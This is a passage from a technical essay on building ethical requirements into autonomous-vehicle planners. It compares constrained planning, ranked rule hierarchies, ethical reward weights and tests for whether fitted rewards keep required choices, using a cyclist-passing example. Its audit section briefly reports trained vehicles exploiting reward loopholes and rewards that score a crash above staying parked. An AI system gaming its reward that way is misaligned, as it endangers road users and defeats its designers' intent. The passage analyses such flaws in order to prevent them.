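Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two reasons for leaving the reward alone. Small changes to a reward can change behaviour in unpredictable ways, and a single number for task and ethics requires converting one into the other. They therefore split the system into a decision model for the task and a moral principle ρ, which classifies a whole policy as moral or immoral:

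maximise V^π, subject to ρ(π)

V^π is the value of policy π for the task. The planner works with the expected number of times the vehicle takes each action in each state, counting later occasions less. The principles tested are linear in these numbers, so standard linear programming finds the best moral policy exactly.

They wrote three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory. Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden states that the vehicle must have no chance of entering. The theory of prima facie duties, in which duties can conflict, becomes a limit on the expected total penalty for neglecting duties. Virtue ethics becomes a rule that the vehicle may take only actions from a set of exemplary trips.

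In the simulations, a car chose its roads and speeds as it drove across a small city. Pedestrian traffic on each road was heavy with probability 0.2. Svegliato and colleagues measured the "price of morality", the largest loss of task value across all states compared with the best policy that ignores ethics. Task value depended on travel time.

| Requirement | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
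| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| The same, and drive below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Imitate cautious trips | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Imitate cautious trips that also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

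The second and fifth rows, for divine command theory and virtue ethics, are identical because both lead to the same speeds. The results here depend more on what the engineers listed than on the theory behind the lists. In the last row, the seemingly minor addition of avoiding highways and crowded places raised the price on the second trip from 22 to 94 per cent.

With a tolerance of 9, the vehicle drove above the speed limit on the first road with some probability. The tolerance allowed some neglect of duties, and the vehicle used that allowance to save time, just as the car in the cyclist example used its spare allowance for closeness to pass every fourth cyclist.

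Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to implement the same requirement in two ways. The car could drive above the limit in light pedestrian traffic or at the limit in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and could never drive above the limit in heavy traffic. When the experts changed the reward, most of their policies either broke the requirement or were slower than necessary. When they defined duties and a tolerance, every policy was optimal and had exactly one permitted violation. The average development time fell from 45 minutes to 24.

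The experiment supports the idea that engineers make fewer mistakes when they can state a requirement directly. But it had only seven participants, and the task suited the new method, since a tolerance can directly express "at most once on average". The task also gave the experts the limit of one. With a requirement such as "give cyclists reasonable room", they would have had to judge what was reasonable in either version.

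A strict principle can also rule out every policy. In de Moura and colleagues' planner, a steering action sometimes drifts to a neighbouring one. If that drift could bring the car too close to the cyclist, a rule that allows no chance of this forbids steady following, and perhaps every other way of moving. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise developers to reconsider its moral implications, but the car needs an action at once.

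Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, offer a fallback. Their planner picks the policy with the lowest probability of an outcome after which somebody could fairly object that another policy would foreseeably have been better. In their example, a diabetic man without insulin can wait for a delivery or steal from a neighbour. Waiting is open to objection if he dies, which has a probability of 0.84, and stealing is always open to objection because it is theft, so the planner chooses waiting. The planner always returns an answer, but this one depends on treating the ban on theft and the loss of life as equally good grounds for objection. People can avoid this by ranking the moral theories, but they then have to agree on a ranking.

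### Least harm first

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, keep harm and good in separate accounts. Each step of a policy promotes a moral value, demotes it or leaves it alone. Promoting a bad value counts as causing harm, and demoting it later counts as repairing harm. The planner first keeps only the policies with the smallest value of

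harm caused − harm repaired + ε · harm repaired, with ε between 0 and 1

and then, among these, looks for the one that does the most good. The last term prevents a policy from causing harm and repairing it at no cost.

They compare three policies, where a lower score is better. The first causes 2 units of harm, repairs none and does 3 units of good, and it scores 2. The second causes 2 units of harm, repairs 1 and does 2 units of good, and it scores 1 + ε. The third causes 1 unit of harm and does 2 units of good, and it scores 1. The third policy therefore ranks best. The first ranks worst although it does the most good, and it would still rank worst if it did 300 units of good.

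The performance weights do not affect this order, but its strictness makes the car too cautious. If closeness counts as harm, stopping (0) always beats waiting (0.1), and the car stops in the road behind every cyclist. If only a pass within 1.5 metres counts as harm, stopping and waiting tie, and progress can decide between them. A strict order therefore needs thresholds below which differences in risk are ignored, and these thresholds determine how much safety the car gives up for progress. Stojanovski and colleagues also do not rank any moral value above another, so a planner that must put injury above discourtesy needs an order with more levels.

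### Ranked rules

Longer priority orders have already been used in automated driving. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes the method used by the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some of them, and developers can add regional rules to an international core. Two rules may also have equal priority or no defined order. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules, in which the top two are not comparable with each other but both rank above a pair of equal rules. When two incomparable rules conflict, the planner has no basis for choosing between them. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this problem by sorting all rules into ranked classes. If two trajectories both break rules in the same highest class,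 the one with the smaller maximum violation is better.

Planning with a strict order can be slow, because N rules allow 2^N combinations of kept and broken rules, or 1,024 for ten rules. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how to turn the order into a single reward. Each rule i has a robustness ρ_i, which is positive when the trajectory keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. Rule 1 is the most important. The reward is

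R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) · step(ρ_i) + ρ_i / N ]

where step is 1 for a kept rule and 0 for a broken one. Veer and colleagues proved that if a is greater than 2 and every ρ_i lies between −a/2 and a/2, a trajectory with a higher rank always gets a higher reward. The reason is that keeping a rule earns more than all the less important rules together.

The cyclist scene could have three rules: no collision, at least 1.5 metres to the cyclist, and a minimum speed. With a = 2.01, the value Veer and colleagues used, the rules are worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Waiting satisfies the first two and earns 12.16, apart from the small robustness terms. Passing close satisfies the first and third and earns 10.13. The robustness terms can narrow the gap of 2.03 by at most about 1, so extra speed can't make passing close score higher than waiting.

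This reward is also a weighted sum, but its weights are calculated from the order of the rules instead of fitted. It works because each rule counts only as kept or broken, so going faster than the minimum speed earns almost nothing. The guarantee holds only if nobody refits the weights. If a fit to consistent drivers multiplied the speed rule's weight by 4.91, the rule would be worth 9.87, more than twice as much as the distance rule, and the car would pass close.

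The order also doesn't help when all options break the same rules. Suppose the car is already beside the cyclist and can pass at 1.4 metres while driving 1 metre per second above the minimum speed, or at 0.2 metres while driving 3 metres per second above it. Both options have the same rank, so the choice depends on their average robustness, which again depends on the scaling of distance and speed. Veer and colleagues convert each rule's result into a robustness with tanh(result / s), where the developer chooses the scale s. With scales of 1 metre and 1 metre per second, the distance and speed terms add up to 0.66 for the wider pass and 0.13 for the closer one. Raising the distance scale to 10 metres changes the sums to 0.75 and 0.87, so the car takes the closer pass.

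To compute the reward, Veer and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve, which the proof does not cover. A trajectory that falls a centimetre short of the 1.5 metres can then score higher than one that exceeds it by a centimetre, which is harmless in practice. The smooth reward also has many local maxima, so their planner first compares 7,776 simple trajectories, which takes less than 0.04 seconds, and then refines the best one. It replans 7 to 10 times a second, but is not guaranteed to find the best trajectory overall.

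Designers still need a basis for choosing the order. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for such planners, notes that different scenarios may need different priorities, such as those involving emergency vehicles or dense traffic. It includes an algorithm that starts from a default order and swaps the priorities of rule groups, one pair at a time, to match people's preferences between trajectories. Like the fits of ethical weights, this method fits human judgements and can reproduce the same faults in them. However, an order has fewer settings than a list of weights, and a change from "safety above comfort" to "comfort above safety" is easier to notice than a change from 4.04 to 9.87.

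### A weight that guarantees compliance

Ethical embedding keeps the sum and calculates an ethical weight that no gain in performance can outweigh. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed it, and their calculation for several ranked values belongs to the same line of work. With one ethical objective, the agent maximises

R_task + w · R_ethical

and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the aim as finding a w for which every optimal policy is also ethically optimal, while interfering with the task as little as possible. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states the central result: if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite w has this property.

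In the cyclist example, a close pass now carries an ethical penalty of one unit, and waiting and stopping carry none. For a single step with p = 1, passing close scores 1.0 − w and waiting scores 0.4, so any w above 0.6 makes waiting the better choice. Waiting also beats stopping, because neither is penalized and waiting makes more progress. If the car plans indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, passing yields 10 units of progress and waiting yields 4, so w has to exceed 6. A finite weight is enough here because only close passes are penalized, so the penalty for closeness no longer accumulates while the car follows the cyclist.

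As in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' grid example, the guarantee holds only for the task reward used to calculate the weight. At p = 4.91, w must exceed 29.5 instead of 6. The result also depends on how the engineers define a violation. If R_ethical is minus the closeness, stopping is the only ethically optimal policy, and a correctly calculated weight makes the car stop. The same happens with random movement if following carries a one-in-a-million chance of a close pass and stopping carries none.

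### The case for the weighted sum

A weighted sum can weigh a tiny risk against a large delay. Under a strict order that puts ethical requirements first, the car must take a twenty-minute detour even if it only lowers the chance of a collision from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11 million. Engineers can prevent this with a threshold, but then passing a cyclist at 1.51 metres is fully acceptable and passing at 1.49 metres is a violation, although the cyclist would hardly notice the difference. A weighted sum also always ranks the available actions, so the car always has one to choose.

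Another drawback of limits on average cost is that one person's protection depends on how many others are around. Suppose the limit on average closeness is 0.02 over all scenes. If one scene in ten has a cyclist, the car may pass close in 25 per cent of encounters. If one scene in twenty has a cyclist, it may do so in 75 per cent. A cyclist in a town with few other cyclists would get less room for that reason alone. With a fixed ratio e/p, the car would make the same choice in the same encounter, however common cyclists are.

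For a given p, a limit on an average also amounts to a weight. With a limit of 0.2 per encounter, the Lagrange multiplier settles at 1.5p, the value at which waiting and passing close are equally good. The advantage of the limit is that training raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 7.36 when p rises from 1 to 4.91, whereas a hand-set weight stays the same unless someone changes it.

Kolker and colleagues object that sums require doubtful exchange rates. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries equal one death. But EthicAR's cost also averages risks across people, and the tolerance in Svegliato and colleagues' system adds up penalties for different duties. Moving the ethical term out of the reward removes the exchange rate between ethics and progress, but not the rates between different harms. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that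 researchers mostly treat ethics either as an additional objective or as a constraint. It recommends treating both techniques as proven useful and focusing on how to represent ethics in them.

A limit does not reward the car for being safer than required, as shown by the experts' policies, which had exactly one violation each. Engineers can therefore combine the two methods by setting a limit in each encounter for the required choice and adding a weighted penalty for risk below that limit. A later performance fit could still cancel the penalty, and the car would then drive right up to the limit without exceeding it.

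## Testing whether the ethical requirements survived

After a fit, the engineers need to know whether the vehicle still makes the required choices, which they can't learn by comparing the ethical weights before and after. In the cyclist example, e stayed at 3 while p rose to 4.91, and the car began to pass close. A joint fit raised e from 3 to 8.36, and the car kept waiting.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a test, similar to a driving test, for machines that maximise a reward. A reward that is a weighted sum passes if its weights lie anywhere in the region that the required preferences allow, which is like the admissible region for the ethical weights. The inequalities that define this region must be strict, or a reward whose weights are all zero would pass.

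The useful measurements are the difference in score between each required choice and its highest-scoring rejected alternative, and how the planner behaves when it drives.

### Rerunning the required choices

A constrained fit satisfies the choices on its list by construction, so rerunning those mainly catches programming errors. Testing choices that the fit never used is more informative. Suppose people also require the car to wait behind the cyclist when the available pass is slightly wider, with a closeness of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Waiting then ranks first only if e/p is above 2. The original weights had a ratio of 3 and would have met this requirement. The joint fit has a ratio of 1.70, so the car passes in this new case, although it still waits in the case used for fitting.

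Fischer and colleagues held back half of their trajectories for testing. For ethical cases, it would be better to hold back whole types of scene, such as every roundabout, because a random split tends to put near-copies of the same case in both the fitting and test sets.

Everyday cases are harder to collect than crashes because people disagree more about how long to wait behind a cyclist than about avoiding a collision. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about one such case. A vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, and a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the line. A required choice for this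 case might therefore be to cross the line and pass wide, which a list containing only "wait" and "pass close" would omit.

When there are many cases, engineers may want a single score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced one, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) develops it further. Ignoring ties, the coefficient is the share of trajectory pairs that the reward ranks as people do minus the share it ranks the other way, so it runs from −1 to 1. A reward that gets nine of ten required choices right scores 0.8, whether the one it gets wrong concerns a cyclist's safety or a slightly abrupt lane change, so the engineers should also list every failure.

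In a simulated driving task with artificial preferences, one of the tests that Brown and colleagues generated needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences, to classify rewards perfectly. A pilot with real human labels reached only 72 per cent accuracy. The guarantees for these tests also assume that the person and the machine describe the scene with the same features. If nobody can inspect a planner's reward, a tester can only observe the planner's actions, which makes exact verification impossible.

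Rerunning the cases doesn't test how the reward treats road users who appear in none of them. If the list has cyclists and pedestrians but no wheelchair users, the weight on wheelchair users could be anything. The rerun also assumes the feature values are correct. In the joint fit, e is 8.36 and waiting wins by 0.4, so underestimating the closeness of the pass by 0.048 produces a tie. Engineers can test for this by repeating each case with errors as large as those their sensors make.

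### The trade-off that the weights imply

Engineers can judge a weight more easily once they convert it into a trade-off. In the cyclist example, passing close adds 0.4 to closeness, so the car will give up to 0.4e/p units of progress to avoid it. If one unit of progress equals ten seconds of travel time, the car accepts a delay of up to 12 seconds before the empty-road fit and up to 2.4 seconds after it, even though e is 3 both times.

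The same conversion works for collisions. Suppose the penalty for hitting the cyclist is 600, passing gains 0.6 units of progress, and there is no penalty for proximity. Passing then scores higher whenever the chance of a collision is below 0.6p/600. This threshold is 1 in 1,000 when p is 1, and 1 in 204 when p is 4.91.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and developed eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

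| What to look for | What they found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour thought to help, instead of for outcomes | In 13 of 19 publications, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the lane |
| A ranking of trajectories that people would reject | In 7 of 9 rewards |
| A tolerance for risk that people would reject | In all 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that a trained vehicle exploits | None that were catastrophic; a racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of its racing line |
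| Missing outcomes | Example: ignoring passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Example: penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Weights tuned by trial and error | In all 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | In 9 of 10 publications |

One test of how these rewards rank outcomes compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a vehicle that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which both scores could be calculated, seven scored the crash higher. In the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, a metre of progress added 1 to the score and complete collision damage subtracted 0.00002, which is the amount added by 0.02 millimetres of progress.

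The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability q of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

G is the undiscounted total reward for a trip. One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. A successful crossing scored 0.8, standing still until time ran out scored −1, and crashing halfway scored −10.1, so q is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. That is about five successful crossings per crash. Crossings were about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher on average than standing still if the vehicle covers more than 0.11 kilometres per collision.

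The stricter of the two rewards required 1.02 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a vehicle at that threshold crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. This estimate is rough, since an earlier version put the figure at 4,666. A very low collision penalty can help a beginner policy learn, because a high one may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers should then raise the penalty as the policy improves, until it reaches the value they want.

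These findings cover rewards from 2020 and earlier, and no later audit appears to have repeated the calculation across the field. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand. Tuning by trial and error has continued. For example, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) sets the weight on collisions and other terminal events empirically.

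The more recent reward in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System* (2024) would fail the same comparison. It adds the vehicle's speed in metres per second at every step and subtracts 200 for a collision, plus 200 for each step in which a collision ahead is imminent. Assume a one-kilometre trip at 8 metres per second, with steps of a tenth of a second. The vehicle earns about 4,940 in the first half. If it then crashes after a full second of imminent danger, the penalties subtract 2,200 and leave about 2,740, while a parked vehicle scores below zero. A vehicle trained on this reward may still drive carefully, because a crash ends the trip and stops it from earning more.

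An implied tolerance can also mislead when part of the safety requirement sits outside the reward. In EthicAR, Li and Okhrin give 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these two numbers alone, driving scores higher than standing still if more than 37.5 per cent of trips succeed. The separate limit on ethical cost should rule out such driving, so engineers have to test the reward and the limit together.

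### Moving the performance weights until a choice flips

Engineers will eventually retune p, so they should know how far it can move. With e at 8.36, the car passes close once p exceeds 5.57 and stops in the road once p falls below 2.09. The joint fit put p at 4.91, so it can increase by only 14 per cent. Engineers should retest any requirement with so little margin after every change.

Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations of changes that flip a choice. In one example, the ethical weight e is 3, the performance weight p is 1 and the braking weight is 0.4. Waiting scores 0.5 on the braking feature, passing scores 0, and waiting leads overall by 0.4. Raising p by half reduces the lead to 0.1, and doubling the braking weight reduces it to 0.2. Doing both reduces it to −0.1, and the car passes close. For a linear score with fixed options, the engineers can calculate the smallest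 combination of changes that flips a choice. For a planner that looks several steps ahead, they have to rerun the planner across a grid of weights.

### Changing the risk term while the rest stays fixed

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) instead changes only the ethical side. It presents a planner that minimises the sum of several costs: deviation from a reference path and speed, closeness to lane markings and road edges, abrupt control, and risk. Risk is the expected severity of a collision, estimated separately from the perspective of the vehicle and of each other road user. These estimates can differ because a crash may hurt one party more, or because only one party sees the other coming.

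The planner uses one of three risk costs:

- Egoistic: J_e = (w_R / N) · Σ γ · R_vehicle
- Altruistic: J_a = (w_R / N) · Σ γ · R_other
- Collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The sums run over the planned time steps and the N other road users. The factor γ depends on how far ahead a step is, and w_R sets the importance of risk relative to the other costs.

The tests covered 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded on US Highway 101. Each scenario ran once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the collective and altruistic costs, assuming in turn that other road users could predict the vehicle well, moderately or poorly. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. In one T-junction scene, the egoistic vehicle turned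 in front of an approaching car, while the collective and altruistic vehicles let it pass.

This came with little loss of progress. At the T-junctions, the vehicle covered an average of 52.3 metres with the egoistic cost and 51.7 to 52.0 with the collective one. The altruistic cost was a poor choice because it put the vehicle at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective cost did. It also reduced the distance covered at the T-junctions to as little as 46.4 metres.

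So behaviour responds to an ethical term in the expected direction when the other terms stay fixed. How strongly it responds to the *size* of the term is still unknown, because Tolksdorf and colleagues report no runs with different values of w_R. Switching from egoistic to collective also adds a weight of w_R/2 on others' risk and cuts the weight on the vehicle's own risk from w_R to w_R/2. Some of the increase in the vehicle's own risk may come from that cut. They also did not refit the path and comfort weights afterwards, and refitting could cancel the effect.

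The formula also shows why monitoring w_R alone is inadequate. Because the formula divides by N, a cyclist's risk counts five times as much when the cyclist is alone as when four other road users are nearby. The implied trade-off for the same cyclist therefore changes with the traffic, even though w_R stays the same.

The measured risks come from the planner's own risk model, which has known faults. The network that predicted other vehicles' movements often produced physically impossible results, which the researchers replaced with a simpler prediction. The other road users also never reacted to the vehicle.

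### Closed-loop driving with rare events

Comparisons between fixed options cannot show how rewards build up as the vehicle drives. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the reward function subtracts 0.1 for each tenth of a second of waiting and 100 for a collision, then without discounting, driving into the obstacle scores higher than waiting once the expected wait exceeds 100 seconds. Only a closed-loop simulation that runs long enough will reveal this problem.

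Random driving includes too few of the encounters that test the ethical requirements. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the car passes close to a cyclist in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a single close pass. If one scene in a hundred has a cyclist, random driving would need about 300,000 scenes to supply them, so the engineers should simulate the encounters directly and report failures per encounter instead of per kilometre. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest using programs that generate critical scenarios, often by altering a scene until the vehicle fails. These programs are good at finding failures but don't measure how common they are, so they complement a representative sample.

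Simulation also misses some failures. Many simulators give the planner the true position of everyone nearby, which removes perception errors from the test. A close pass looks harmless if the simulated cyclist follows a recorded path and never wobbles in response to the car.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the 2023 proposal would fit the same planner to the same recordings in four ways: with performance weights only, with the ethical weights frozen, with the two groups of weights fitted alternately, and with all weights fitted together under constraints. The recordings should include plenty of slow driving near cyclists and pedestrians, and no driver should appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers could resample the encounters to create versions of the data in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of drivers pass close, since the result probably depends on how far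 drivers' behaviour contradicts the requirements.

The test would need two outcome measures. The first is human likeness on unseen recordings. It should be reported separately for scenes where drivers met the requirements and scenes where they did not, because a fit that protects cyclists has to look less human where drivers did not. The second is the share of held-out required choices that the planner carries out in closed loop, including choices like following a cyclist instead of stopping. Telling a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one would take about 200 held-out cases per fit if the samples were independent, and usually fewer here because every fit is tested on the same cases.

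The cyclist example illustrates the test on a small scale. One scene in ten has a cyclist, 80 per cent of drivers pass close, and the held-out choice is the slightly wider pass described earlier. The last column gives the increase in p that would change the fitted choice.

| Fit | p | e | Average log-likelihood | Fitted choice | Held-out choice | Room for p to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
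| Performance only | 4.44 | 0 | −0.240 | Passes close | Passes | None |
| Frozen | 4.76 | 3 | −0.229 | Passes close | Passes | None |
| Alternating | 8.60 | 13.90 | −0.321 | Waits | Passes | 8% |
| Constrained, fixed margin | 4.91 | 8.36 | −0.262 | Waits | Passes | 14% |
| Constrained, margin as a share of e | 4.03 | 9.07 | −0.309 | Waits | Waits | 50% |

The frozen fit describes the drivers best but gets both choices wrong. Alternation corrects the fitted choice but not the held-out one. Only the constrained fit with the larger, proportional margin gets both right. These numbers come from invented features, so they show what the experiment could distinguish but can't predict its result.

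Tests on real recordings would support the proposal if alternation kept clearly more held-out choices than freezing and lost little likeness to drivers where they behaved acceptably. If the constrained fit did at least as well as alternation, there would be little reason to alternate. If freezing did as well as both, cancellation would be rarer in practice than expected from the arithmetic.

A separate team should write the held-out cases and keep them from the engineers until the fits are final. Knox and colleagues warn that tuning a reward until the vehicle behaves well can overfit it to the situations in the test. If engineers see a failure, adjust a weight and rerun the same cases, those cases become part of the fit and the engineers need new ones.
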